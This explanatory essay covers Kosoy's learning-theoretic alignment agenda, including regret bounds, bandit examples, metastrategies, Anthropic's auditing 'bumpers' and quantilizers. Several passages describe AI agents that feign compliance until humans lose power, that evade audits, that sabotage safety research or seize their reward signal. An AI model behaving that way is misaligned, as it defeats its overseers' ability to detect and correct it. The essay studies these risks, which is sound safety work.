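# Deriving AI alignment designs from provable learning guarantees

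## Learning agents, regret, and the proposal to prove alignment in advance

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what the people responsible for them intend. Learning theory is the branch of mathematics and computer science that studies what a program can learn from experience, how much experience it needs, and under what assumptions. Some alignment researchers want to use learning theory to state mathematically a property that an AI system should have, and to prove that a given kind of learner has it before anyone builds the system. Vanessa Kosoy has put this proposal most explicitly. In her learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme she set out in 2018, researchers state alignment problems in the language of learning theory and judge a solution by what they can prove about it. Most of the theorems they look for are regret bounds, which are upper limits on how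 much worse a learner does than someone who knew from the start how the world works.

### Agents and environments

In this theory, an agent is anything that alternately chooses actions and receives observations. The environment is whatever the agent interacts with, and theorists model it as a rule that gives the probability of each observation after each history of actions and observations. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability for each possible action, after each history. These definitions don't depend on how the agent works inside, so a theorem about a policy holds for a lookup table, a neural network or a person that follows it.

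A utility function assigns a number to every possible history, with higher numbers for better histories. Often the number is a sum of rewards, one for each step. Any formally specified function can define these rewards, so they need not be signals that somebody sends to the agent. Because outcomes are uncertain, theorists compare policies by expected utility, the average utility over possible histories, weighted by their probability.

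If the interaction has no fixed end, the sum of rewards can be infinite. The usual remedy is to multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ, the time discount, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts about 37% as much as an immediate one, and the weights add up to 100, so the agent in effect plans about 100 steps ahead. With γ = 0.999, it plans about 1,000 steps ahead.

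The standard model of an environment in which actions have lasting consequences is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state, and that state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. How the environment reached that state doesn't affect these probabilities. For a delivery robot, the state might be its position and battery charge. Running the battery down now limits where the robot can go later, so a good policy has to take later rewards into account.

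The agent does not know which environment it is in. The hypothesis class is the set of possible environments for which a theorist claims a guarantee. A larger class assumes less about the world, which makes the guarantee more useful but harder to prove. A prior is the set of weights a learner gives the hypotheses before it sees any data. Once data arrives, a Bayesian learner multiplies each weight by the probability of that data under the hypothesis, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

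### Regret

A learning agent's regret is the expected utility of a comparator policy minus the agent's own expected utility. The comparator is usually the best policy for someone who knows the true environment. Regret is a better measure of learning than raw utility, which also depends on how much utility the environment makes available. A regret bound is a proved upper limit on regret under stated assumptions.

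The simplest setting in which to see one is the multi-armed bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. Suppose a player pulls one of two machines in each of 10,000 rounds. On each pull, machine A pays 1 with probability 0.6 and machine B pays 1 with probability 0.5; otherwise they pay nothing. The player knows neither probability. Someone who knew both would always pull A and expect to win 6,000. Each pull of B wins 0.1 less than A in expectation, so the player's regret is 0.1 times the expected number of pulls of B. With more machines, as *Multi-armed bandits and beyond* sets out, each inferior machine's expected payout per pull is subtracted from the best machine's, the difference is multiplied by the expected number of times the player pulls the inferior machine, and regret is the sum of these products.

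A player who always chooses at random pulls B about 5,000 times in 10,000 rounds and loses about 500. The loss is about 1,000 over 20,000 rounds and 2,000 over 40,000. Regret grows in proportion to time because the player learns nothing, so the share of bad pulls never changes. If regret is "sublinear", meaning that it grows more slowly than time, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The player must then be pulling clearly inferior machines in an ever smaller share of the rounds, and in that sense is learning.

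Now suppose the player tries each machine 1,000 times and then commits to whichever paid more. The trial phase costs 1,000 × 0.1 = 100. Committing to A adds no further loss, but committing to B costs 0.1 in each of the remaining 8,000 rounds, or 800. The expected total loss therefore depends on how likely the player is to commit to B.

It can be bounded by pairing the pulls in order and subtracting B's payout from A's in each pair. Each difference lies between −1 and 1 and has a mean of 0.1. The player can choose B only if the average of the 1,000 differences is zero or below, at least 0.1 under its mean. Hoeffding's inequality (1963) limits how often the average of n independent, bounded quantities is that far below its mean. For quantities with a range of 2, the limit is exp(−2 × n × 0.1² / 2²), which for n = 1,000 is exp(−5), or about 0.0067. The possible mistake therefore adds at most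 800 × 0.0067, a little over 5, and the total regret is at most about 105.

That figure is a rather loose upper bound. Applying the same inequality to the 2,000 payouts individually instead of in pairs lowers the bound on the chance of a mistake to exp(−10), and the usual normal approximation gives a chance of a few in a million. The true regret is very close to 100. Such gaps between proven bounds and actual results are common in learning theory.

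The calculation also used the 0.1 gap between the machines, which the player does not know. Slivkins's *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives a proof that does not need the gap. After N tries of each machine over a total of T rounds, both averages almost certainly lie within a margin of √(2 log T / N) of the true means. If they do and the player still picks the worse machine, its average must have been at least as high as the better machine's, so the true means differ by at most two margins. The total loss is therefore at most about N from the trial phase plus a term of order T × √(log T / N) from the remaining rounds. More trials raise the first term and lower the second. The two balance when N is about T^(2/3) × (log T)^(1/3), or roughly 970 tries of each machine for 10,000 rounds, and the regret is then also of order T^(2/3) × (log T)^(1/3).

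N needs to grow with T. A player who always stopped at 1,000 tries would keep a fixed chance of being stuck with the wrong machine, and in a long enough game the regret would again grow in proportion to time.

So "explore first" learns the best machine in the long run, but *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) remarks that it does not do so as efficiently as possible. One improvement is to alternate between the machines and drop one as soon as the data show, with high confidence, that it is worse. Slivkins shows that the regret then grows roughly as √T. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a thousand times as many rounds multiplies the √T bound by about 32 and the explore-first bound by 100. No algorithm can guarantee a bound of lower order than √T that holds for all pairs of machines at once.

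### What the proof assumes

Slivkins lists three assumptions behind these results. Each machine's payouts are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The payouts are bounded, here between 0 and 1. The player sees only the chosen machine's payout.

Hoeffding's inequality requires the independence, and the step from the trial phase to the later rounds requires the distributions to stay the same. If the machines swap their probabilities after round 2,000, the player who has just committed to A loses 0.1 in every remaining round and ends with a regret of about 900, well above the random chooser's 500. The theorem is still true, but it does not apply to these machines because their distributions change.

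The bound on payouts matters in a similar way. A machine that paid a million once in a million pulls would average 1 per pull, more than A, yet a trial of 1,000 pulls would pay nothing in 999 cases out of 1,000. The limit on what the player sees matters for a different reason. A player who saw both payouts in every round could learn about B while pulling A, so exploring would not require giving up any payout.

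A player using explore first also needs to know T in advance to set N. A player who instead explores at random in a slowly falling share of the rounds does not need to know T, and gets a bound of the same order at every point in the game. A further assumption, that the payout is what the player wants, is easy to overlook because it is part of the definition of regret.

A bad pull on a slot machine loses reward only in that round, because the machine has no memory. In a Markov decision process, an action can change what is available for a long time afterwards, and the learner has to compete with a comparator that would have acted differently from the start. The natural counterpart of sublinear regret in this setting uses time discounting. With utility scaled to lie between 0 and 1 for every discount factor γ, a hypothesis class is learnable if some family of policies, one for each γ, has regret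 that tends to zero in every environment of the class as γ approaches 1 and the agent takes a longer view. Some classes are not learnable because they contain environments in which a single step can permanently forfeit most of the value.

### Guarantees in every environment and guarantees on average

The definition of learnability just given requires small regret in *every* environment of the class, which theorists call a frequentist guarantee. For example, the player who tries each machine 1,000 times in a 10,000-round game has an expected loss of at most 1,000, whatever the two probabilities are. The loss is largest when one machine always pays and the other never does, because the player wastes 1,000 trial pulls on the machine that never pays. After the trials, the player is certain to choose the right machine.

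A Bayesian guarantee covers only the average over environments drawn from the prior. In a casino where 99 of every 100 pairs of machines are the 0.6 and 0.5 pair and the other is the always-and-never pair, a player who picks a pair at random has an expected regret of at most about 114 (99% of 105, plus 1% of 1,000). But a player who sits at the rare pair can still have a regret of 1,000.

A frequentist bound implies a Bayesian bound of the same size for any prior over the class. A Bayesian bound implies a bound for a single environment only after it is divided by that environment's prior weight. For a pair with a weight of 1%, the average of 114 alone implies only that regret is at most 11,400, which is more than an agent could lose in 10,000 rounds. A Bayesian guarantee is therefore informative about environments to which the prior gives substantial weight but much less informative about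 the rest, so its usefulness depends heavily on who chose the prior and how.

### Starting from the property

Explore first and the alternating method are quite different procedures, but both achieve sublinear regret on every pair of machines with fixed and bounded payouts. A theorist could have stated that requirement before knowing either procedure. Kosoy proposes to work on alignment in the same order. The first step is to state a desideratum, a precise property that would make a system safe or aligned in the intended respect. The second is to search for an algorithm that provably has that property.

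Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, calls this the desiderata-first approach. He contrasts it with an algorithms-first approach, in which researchers start with a kind of algorithm that seems likely to lead to powerful AI, such as a deep neural network or a brain-like algorithm, and look for ways to make it safe. He thinks the two approaches are closer than they sound. Researchers who prove that a particular algorithm has a desirable property can always call that property a desideratum afterwards, and those who start from desiderata will usually have some algorithms in mind when deciding which desiderata are achievable.

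Four years before Kosoy's programme, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, had already based its technical agenda on defining the problem before solving it. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) divided a formal understanding of an AI system into two parts, knowing precisely what problem the system should solve and knowing why this particular system should be expected to solve it. They argued that the second part has to wait until there is a system, but that the problem itself can be studied now. They compared this to chess, where searching the full tree of possible games is infeasible, but a programmer without the ideas of a game tree and of backtracking through it would struggle to justify trusting any practical shortcut.

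Soares and Fallenstein cited Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's "universal measure of intelligence" as an example of the kind of formal statement they wanted. The measure scores an agent by how well it learns an unknown environment and collects reward there. They thought it was inadequate, partly because an agent that seized control of its own observations could score very well.

Kosoy's essay of 2018 asks for formal statements too, and looks for them in learning theory. It names five features of the agenda:

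1. Alignment theory is part of a general, abstract theory of intelligence. By intelligence Kosoy means the ability to choose in ways that promote one's goals in an environment one does not fully know, which is close to what low regret measures.
2. Research starts from desiderata and axiomatic definitions, not from specific algorithms. An algorithm serves mainly to prove that a guarantee is achievable, and Kosoy is content to throw it away afterwards.
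3. Alignment problems are to be stated in the language of learning theory. The tools are mostly those of mainstream AI theorists, while the priorities differ.
4. The test of a solution is its formal mathematical properties. The eventual aim is a quantitative theory of risk, which might for instance estimate, with error margins, the probability that a given AI turns out misaligned. Kosoy described her own results up to then as coarse and their models as grossly oversimplified.
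5. Mathematical intuition from learning theory guides the approach to philosophical questions, such as what it means for an imperfectly rational person to have values.

The essay also sets an order for the mathematical work. The first question about any desideratum is whether a learner with unlimited computing power could meet it, given the information it receives. The second is whether a learner could meet it in computing time that grows moderately with the number of hypotheses. That still allows a great deal of computation, because there are around 2^100 programs of 100 bits. Kosoy leaves until last the requirement that the computation stay manageable for the whole hypothesis class, which in 2018 theorists could meet only in narrow settings, such as environments with few states.

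## The argument for having a theory before building

A research programme that leaves practical algorithms until last will take a long time to produce anything a developer could run, and AI companies are not waiting for it. Kosoy therefore needs a reason why the theory should come first. Her essays and interviews supply one, which comes down to four premises:

1. Developers may get only one try at building an AI system powerful enough to be dangerous.
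2. Without a theory, nobody can extrapolate reliably from present systems to larger or differently designed ones.
3. Intelligence and values are natural concepts, so a compact theory of them exists to be found.
4. Researchers can find that theory in time, or the building can wait.

Someone who accepts that testing is not enough has a reason to worry about AI, but they have no reason to do learning theory if they think that no useful theory exists or that it will come too late.

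### One try

Kosoy wrote in 2018 that success or failure may be decided in a single attempt, which would leave little evidence for the assumptions a design relies on. Engineers normally learn from a failure and build a better version, but she worries about a failure that leaves nobody able to correct it. In her scenario, AI agents go along with people's wishes because people have power over them. People gradually hand the economy over to these agents, until the agents no longer need anyone's approval and act differently. Every earlier test would have shown good behaviour, even if the agents' abilities had grown quite smoothly.

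In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy also explained why she expects capable systems to arrive before aligned ones. Enough blind search for things that succeed in an open-ended world will produce a capable agent, as evolution produced the human brain. Nothing similar directs the search towards human values, which she regards as a tiny part of the space of possible values.

The AI company Anthropic disputes that developers get only one try, at least for the first systems with the abilities of human experts. Its 2025 post *Putting up Bumpers* argues that if such a system were misaligned enough to do unrecoverable harm, some known technique could probably reveal this before the harm happened. Developers could then retrain the system and try again. The post cites as evidence that thorough testing could have caught essentially every misaligned model up to then, and that widely used models had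 not departed deeply from their developers' intentions. The post predates the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside organizations' systems.

Kosoy answers that such a record comes from systems too weak to pose the problem, because the catastrophe she fears requires a much more sophisticated model of the world than they had. Anthropic limits its claim to systems that are not substantially superhuman. The two positions are compatible if developers get many tries with the earlier systems and only one with the later ones. In that case, what developers learn from the earlier systems has to carry over to the later ones.

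### Extrapolating from present systems

Kosoy doubts that measurements of current AI systems will carry over to future ones without a theory. A measured trend can hold for a while and then break, as in a phase transition. Someone who had measured water only between 20°C and 5°C would have no evidence that it freezes at 0°C. Developers may also switch to different algorithms, and the old measurements would then describe systems that nobody uses. The gap between current and future systems is especially wide for the AI she thinks people need, which would have to defend them against dangerous AI by modelling the world and planning better than any human. She told Petillo that a system trained to imitate people would have to generalize far beyond its training data to do this, and that nobody knows whether it would still behave well.

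A theory would help partly by making assumptions visible. The regret bound for the slot machines holds on the condition that the payout probabilities stay fixed, so a player knows what to check before relying on it. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an update on her programme, Kosoy argues that proving a design aligned within a model reduces the problem to becoming confident in the model's assumptions. She compares this to cryptography, where a provably secure protocol does not protect someone who uses their birthday as a password. She also expects a theory to help people who never calculate with it, just as engineers reason better about engines if they know what heat, work and entropy are.

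Current theory also has an extrapolation problem. Most leading AI systems use deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, and Kosoy says nobody has a good theory of why it works. Some theorems imply that training is intractable for arbitrary data, even when a network could fit the data perfectly. Yet training often succeeds on real problems, presumably because the world has some helpful property that mathematicians have not yet described.

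She described three ways researchers might close this gap, all of them still hopes at the time. They could develop a theory of deep learning and combine it with her theory of agents, or they could invent new algorithms that the theory covers from the start. If neither worked, they could reason by analogy from simple algorithms that have proofs to practical ones that don't. For example, deep Q-learning, which trains a neural network to estimate the value of actions, is analogous to an older algorithm that theorists understand well.

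Anthropic's post relies on a shorter extrapolation. It treats human-level automated researchers as different only in degree from the systems of 2025, so that similar methods should align both. How much theory developers need therefore depends on how far they intend to go beyond the systems they have tested.

### Whether intelligence has a simple core

Kosoy thinks intelligence has a compact mathematical theory, unlike Rococo architecture or the shape of Africa's coastline. She considers the ability to pursue goals in a partly unknown world a natural concept because it strongly influences what happens in the universe, and she conjectures that natural concepts have useful theories. She extends the conjecture to values. Alien designers of AI would also need to transfer their values to it, so the general concept cannot be peculiar to humans, even if the content of human values is. She expects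 "human values" to be about as well defined as the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers can use in calculations even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun.

Kosoy is less confident that a powerful AI could run on simple mathematical principles rather than a huge collection of rules of thumb that designers found by trial and error. Her evidence for this possibility is that humans evolved in one kind of environment and then solved problems in very different ones. A commenter on the 2018 essay replied that the human brain itself looks like a product of trial and error, so human success should count as evidence for the opposite view.

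Kosoy answered that the brain might have a simple core surrounded by a lot of "legacy code", and that how it came about does not settle whether it does. She compared two hypotheses. Under the first, a simple algorithm can solve problems across a very broad domain. Trial and error on a narrow set of those problems has a reasonable chance of finding it, because simple algorithms are easier to find, and whoever has it can then solve the other problems in the domain. Under the second, intelligence is a collection of unrelated tricks, each for its own problem. Selection for finding food and avoiding predators would then produce those skills and almost nothing else, and it would be an astonishing coincidence if a species that evolved this way later landed on the moon.

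A third hypothesis in the discussion was that intelligence consists of many innovations, each of which helps a little across a fairly broad range of tasks. Its proponent compared intelligence to the human body, saying the body has no simple core but many features that are useful for handling all sorts of objects. Kosoy replied that the body does have a simple core (a spine, jointed arms and legs, and hands with fingers) and that the rest adds efficiency. She found the hypothesis plausible, but thought that only a few of the innovations would matter on her coarse measure of performance, which ignores polynomial differences in computing time and logarithmic factors in regret.

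Human success in new environments is strong evidence against the view that intelligence is a collection of unrelated tricks. But it does little to distinguish a simple core from a large stock of broadly useful innovations, because either would make that success likely. A moon landing also draws on knowledge that many people accumulated over generations, so it is weak evidence about the algorithm in any one brain. The coarse measure of efficiency is a further problem, because it treats running times of n and n³ as equivalent, although for n = 1,000,000 the first is a million steps and the second is 10¹⁸. A theory at that level might explain what agents can learn in principle without identifying which practical designs will learn it.

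A related dispute was about what the theory would have to explain. A commenter suggested that evolution had tried many priors and kept one that suits this world, in which case humans need not have an algorithm that works well in almost every environment. Kosoy thought this relied too much on coincidence, since a Bayesian agent with a simple prior can do very badly in a particular world. If it takes seriously the hypothesis that lifting its left arm will send it to hell, it never lifts the arm and so never learns that the hypothesis is false. The commenter agreed that theorists do need to explain one fact, that some simple prior does well in this universe. The explanation might be mostly about the universe and only partly about agents.

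### The conservative and incrementalist metastrategies

In a later essay Kosoy turned from whether a theory exists to how society should go about solving alignment. She calls a general approach to reaching a solution, in time and effectively, a metastrategy. Her own preference is the conservative one:

1. Stop as much work on AI capabilities as possible outside this process.
2. Develop the mathematical theory of agents until researchers can propose ways to align AI with high confidence. Ideally, solve the problems in an order that leaves results with direct uses in building more capable AI until last.
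3. Design and run experiments that test the theory and carry little risk if it is wrong or its assumptions fail.
4. If the experiments reveal problems, return to the theory.
5. Run gradually more ambitious tests until it is safe to deploy an AI defence system, which would stop unaligned AI or prevent anyone from building it.

Kosoy contrasts this with the incrementalist metastrategy, which is roughly what she takes the more safety-conscious AI companies to present as their plan:

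1. Find an advance in AI capabilities by any means, including trial and error.
2. Find a way to align the new design, preferably one that should also work for later designs.
3. Check the result with experiments and with interpretability tools, which examine what happens inside a system.
4. If the check fails, look for another way to align the design.
5. If current capabilities are sufficient, deploy an AI defence system.
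6. Start again with the next advance.

Both include experiments. They differ in whether researchers understand a capability before they create it.

Kosoy's first objection to incrementalism is that new capabilities are hard to keep secret until someone has aligned them. If one becomes known before then, less responsible developers can add the next advance straight away. She says that companies share many technical details and that employees take knowledge with them when they leave. Theoretical results can leak too, but a developer usually needs further steps to turn them into a working system. She compares deliberately looking for capable, poorly understood designs to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make pathogens more dangerous to study them.

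Her second charge is that incrementalists cannot measure alignment. A company might count a system as aligned if it behaves well enough to sell, but agents that comply only while people have power over them would also pass that test. Interpretability tools might do better, but without a theory or some other reliable measurement, developers cannot tell whether the tools work. Kosoy adds that companies patch problems such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) and keep increasing capabilities without a general solution.

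The third charge against incrementalism is that progress is unpredictable. A sufficiently new design may make existing alignment methods useless, leaving developers unable to align it while knowledge of the design spreads. A large jump in ability can also open a gap between the most capable AI and the most capable aligned AI, and a wide enough gap could be catastrophic. Kosoy acknowledged that the few years in which companies had defended incrementalism had brought few large surprises, so this charge was mostly a prediction about future progress.

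### Anthropic's bumpers

Anthropic's post defends something close to incrementalism, though it accepts part of her criticism. The approach is named after bumpers, the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers train a general model and then fine-tune it to be helpful, harmless and honest. During fine-tuning they audit it with many largely independent methods, including interpretability tools and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. If an audit finds a warning sign, they look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. They keep monitoring the model after release.

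The post hypothesizes that this loop will fairly probably end after a reasonably small number of rounds with a model that shows no warning signs, and that this model will very probably be aligned. Another reason it gives for prioritizing the loop is that alignment theory is "not tractable in the short term". Anthropic did not expect competing developers to wait for a theory that might take many years.

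The post acknowledges that developers who rely on bumpers largely give up on confident, principled arguments for safety, and that every round of testing and retraining selects a little for models that the tests miss. Suppose the audits pass every aligned model and miss 1% of misaligned ones. If half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, about 1% of the models that pass are misaligned. If only one attempt in 1,000 does, developers need about 91 attempts on average to get a pass, and about 91% of the models that pass are misaligned. This calculation assumes that developers learn nothing from each failure, whereas Anthropic expects them to find and fix the cause. But the example shows how much the value of the same audits depends on how hard alignment is, which the audits do not measure directly.

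Anthropic would answer the charge about measurement by testing the audits themselves. One team would build deliberately misaligned models and try to get them past every bumper. If the team succeeds, the audits need work. The post concedes that a failure would be only indirect evidence that the audits work, because a model can be misaligned in many other ways. It also says that the assumptions behind bumpers will probably start to fail for systems substantially better than humans at reasoning. Anthropic hopes that human-level AI systems will be doing much of the safety research by then. So Kosoy and Anthropic largely agree that trial and error has a limit. Anthropic thinks this approach can get developers as far as an automated researcher they can trust, but Kosoy doubts that anyone could establish that trust without a theory.

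### Whether mathematics is the right route

A commenter on the metastrategies essay objected that Kosoy had combined two separate proposals, to go more slowly and to rely mainly on mathematics. He could see reasons for caution but found no evidence for relying on mathematics, only intuitions and preferences. He doubted that anyone could work mathematically from atoms to human values in a form a programmer could implement. Machine learning and psychology seemed more useful to him, and researchers in both use mathematics without depending much on provable formulations of their problems.

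Another reader asked whether this showed that such fields can make AI safe or that they are still too immature to do so. The commenter agreed that the practices of other fields do not settle the question, and restated his point as a claim that there is no evidence for the mathematical route.

Kosoy had already answered critics who doubt that her kind of theory is possible. She wrote that a competent civilization would at least make a serious attempt to create it before trying something else. This is a good argument for funding the attempt, since a few dozen theorists cost very little compared with the systems that companies are building, and even a failed attempt would be informative. It is a weaker argument for making everyone wait, because it leaves open how long an attempt should go on before people conclude that it has failed. It also doesn't provide the evidence that the commenter asked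 for. A civilization that had time to wait might sensibly try mathematics and psychology at the same time. Kosoy treats the point as suggestive and says that it does not prove what is best for our actual civilization.

### Time, and mathematics written by AI

Kosoy is least sure of the premise about time. She says the main way her metastrategy could fail is that dangerous AI arrives before the theory is ready. In 2023 she was fairly optimistic that her agenda would lead to a solution but found it much harder to say whether it would do so in time, with most of the work still to do. She told Petillo that she expected multiple decades before AI posed an existential risk. In its post, Anthropic considered it plausible that models could automate much of AI research within a couple of years. Kosoy supports efforts to slow development, and thinks people should use the extra time to build the theory.

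AI systems that write mathematics could reduce the time needed to develop a theory. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal version of its Astra model had solved or made major progress on ten open problems. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that the computation to find these results would cost about $2,000 at its public prices for another model. On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times, in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

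OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction on which the other two depended. The company revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but is concerned about the proofs that haven't been checked this way.

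Even so, a theorist with a precise question can now hope to get an answer with much less effort than before. This could suit Kosoy's agenda. She says it contains many well-prepared problems that people can work on in parallel, and she has described its main bottleneck as a shortage of theorists. But somebody still has to read the answers. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof.

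As mathematics becomes easier to do, it can also remove assumptions that theorists were relying on. In 2018 Kosoy held that researchers should either prove the mathematical assumptions behind an aligned design or support them with considerable evidence, and she gave the prominent conjectures of computational complexity theory as her model. On 26 October OpenAI claimed to have refuted one of these, the exponential time hypothesis. It holds that no algorithm can solve every puzzle in a certain family of logic puzzles in time that grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of yes-or-no variables. Inc. Russia reported that hundreds of papers had used the hypothesis, and two of the researchers who proposed it in 1999 agreed to help check the refutation. If the refutation stands, theorems that assume the hypothesis remain valid deductions but no longer establish their conclusions. A safety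 proof that rests on an unproven conjecture could fail in the same way, though it is better to learn this before anyone has built the system.

A proof also establishes only the statement as written. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge examined OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, and found that the Lean proof did not match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks that the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). A dispute over OpenAI's work in particle physics is closer to the problem in alignment. OpenAI called one construction a completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles. The critical blog post *The Shepherds Release the Flock* objects that the construction has nothing to do with the Standard Model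 because it lacks a Higgs field, an essential part of that theory, and even a flawless proof about the construction would not answer that objection.

Physicists can settle such a question because they know a great deal about what the Standard Model contains. Kosoy says alignment has no agreed test of whether a definition is right, and she proposes judging definitions by their simplicity and by how well they fit intuition in clear cases. Faster proofs can help indirectly by showing what a definition implies. In her 2023 update, she considers a natural-looking requirement that regret stay small whenever the environment has a short description and the agent can always recover from its mistakes. She then describes an environment in which the agent must guess a password. A 20-bit password takes only 20 bits to write down, but there are over a million possibilities, and an agent that starts over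 after each wrong entry may have to try a large share of them. No learner can meet the requirement, so theorists have to change it. An AI system might find many such counterexamples quickly, but people would still have to decide which replacement captures what they care about.

That division of labour also affects how much people need to trust the AI that does the mathematics. Anthropic worries that misaligned automated researchers could sabotage safety work. A Lean check protects against an invalid proof whatever the motives of the system that wrote it. But it doesn't check whether the definition of alignment is the right one, so people would still have to trust the system if it also chose the definition.

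## How a bound on regret becomes a claim about alignment

For the slot machines, regret was the payout that the player missed, and the player wanted only payouts. An AI system that acts for a user is judged by how well things go by the user's own standards, which the system cannot observe directly. Suppose a theorist nevertheless defines utility as what the user values, and then proves that the system's regret is small. The system must then do nearly as well for the user as a policy written with full knowledge of the world and of the user's values. The bound on regret is therefore also a guarantee about alignment, because performing well now means giving the user what they value.

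A bound on regret supports a claim about alignment only if utility depends on what happens to the user, not on a signal the system receives. If utility were the sum of the scores a user types in, an agent that took over the keyboard and typed top scores would have almost no regret. Soares and Fallenstein saw a similar weakness in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. If utility depends on the user's actual situation, taking over the keyboard doesn't increase it and probably reduces it a great deal.

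The user's values then become an unknown feature of the environment, which the system has to learn about indirectly. Consider a cleaning robot that finds papers on a desk. The user may want to keep them or want them gone, and utility is 1 if the robot gets this right and 0 if it doesn't. A robot that keeps the papers with probability p has a regret of 1 − p if the user wants to keep them and p if the user wants them gone. If nothing the robot can observe depends on what the user wants, p is the same in both cases, so the regret is at least 0.5 in one of them, however intelligent the robot is. If the robot can ask, and asking lowers utility by 0.01, its regret is 0.01 in both cases, provided the user answers truthfully.

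A theorem of this kind needs an assumption that links what people value to what they say or do. It also assumes that a utility function can represent a person's values.

### What small regret implies about catastrophe

Let utility lie between 0 and 1, and let a catastrophe score 0. If the system causes a catastrophe with probability p, its expected utility is at most 1 − p, because even a perfect outcome in every other case scores only 1. Now suppose the best policy expects V and the system's regret is at most e. Its expected utility is then at least V − e. Both statements can hold only if

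p ≤ 1 − V + e.

With V = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the probability of catastrophe is at most 2%. With V = 0.6 and the same regret, the bound rises to 41%, so small regret guarantees very little when even the best policy is expected to do badly.

A policy can meet the regret bound and still carry the full 41% risk. Suppose the best policy always produces an outcome worth 0.6. A gamble with a 59% chance of perfection and a 41% chance of catastrophe has an expected utility of 0.59, so its regret is only 0.01. Someone who finds this gamble appalling has chosen the wrong utility function. They could instead give every outcome short of catastrophe a score of at least 0.99. If some policy is sure to avoid catastrophe, V is then at least 0.99, and a regret of 0.01 again limits the risk to 2%. But the differences between ordinary outcomes now fit into the top hundredth of the scale, so a system with a regret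 of 0.01 might do nothing useful. Guaranteeing that it is useful as well as safe requires a much smaller regret, which usually takes more data.

It also matters whether the bound is frequentist or Bayesian. If V = 0.99 and e = 0.01 are only averages over the prior, the 2% is an average too, so catastrophe could be certain in environments that together have 2% of the prior weight.

The guarantee also depends on the choice of comparator. Suppose a task either succeeds (1) or fails (0), a user working alone succeeds 60% of the time, and someone with full knowledge of the world would succeed 99% of the time. A system that does as well as the user has no regret against the user and a regret of 0.39 against the fully informed policy. A bound of 0.01 against the user means that switching the system on raises the chance of failure by at most one percentage point, to 41%. The task may still be dangerous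 under this bound, but the system is not what makes it dangerous. A bound of 0.01 against the informed policy would limit the chance of failure to 2%, but it is far harder to prove.

### Why an accurate reward model is not enough

A system that learns a model of what the user values, then chooses whatever the model rates highest, can have very high regret even if the model is accurate on average. Suppose 10,000 plans appear equally often in the training data. The model rates 9,999 of them correctly, and the best of these is worth 0.9. The remaining plan is a catastrophe worth 0, but the model gives it a score of 1. The model's average error is 0.0001, yet the system chooses the catastrophe every time and has a regret of 0.9.

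A limit on the model's *largest* error would limit the system's loss. If the model's score for every plan were within 0.01 of the true value, the chosen plan could be at most 0.02 worse than the best one, because the model could underrate the best plan by 0.01 and overrate the chosen one by the same amount. But training normally measures the average error on the data, and a system that picks the highest-scoring plan tends to pick one the model overrates.

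*The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* is a programme for studying when a learned reward is good enough to optimize. One of its papers, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* by Fluri and colleagues, states the problem in its subtitle, "Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret". The agenda also points out that the numerical difference between two reward functions is a poor measure of how much they disagree. Adding 1,000 to the reward of every plan makes the difference enormous but leaves the ranking unchanged. If one function gives two plans rewards of 0.001 and −0.001, and another function swaps them, the difference is tiny but the preferences are opposite. One aim of the agenda is to find a better measure of distance, from which theorists could derive a bound on regret.

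Even with a better measure, theorists would need to know how far the learned reward is from the true reward, which no data set contains. For example, inverse reinforcement learning infers what people want from how they behave. Such an algorithm might assume that people discount the future at a constant rate. If they actually give extra weight to the immediate future, it may infer the wrong values from their behaviour. The agenda concludes that people should trust a method only if moderate errors in such psychological assumptions cause no more than moderate errors in the learned reward. This is the same problem as the cleaning robot's, except that the user's answers are now ambiguous.

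### Quantilizers

The maximizer in the example failed because it put all its probability on a plan that made up only a ten-thousandth of the data. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, designed the quantilizer, an agent that cannot concentrate its probability so heavily. It starts from a baseline, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely the human is to take them. It ranks these actions by estimated utility, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random in proportion to the baseline probabilities.

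A quantilizer that keeps only the top fraction q of its baseline makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before. This gives the safety bound, since the expected value of any cost that is never negative can rise by at most a factor of 1/q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a quantilizer that picks from the top 1%, whose expected cost is at most 100 times the baseline's. If the baseline is a human who would cause a disaster once in 10,000 tries, this quantilizer would cause one at most once in 100 tries.

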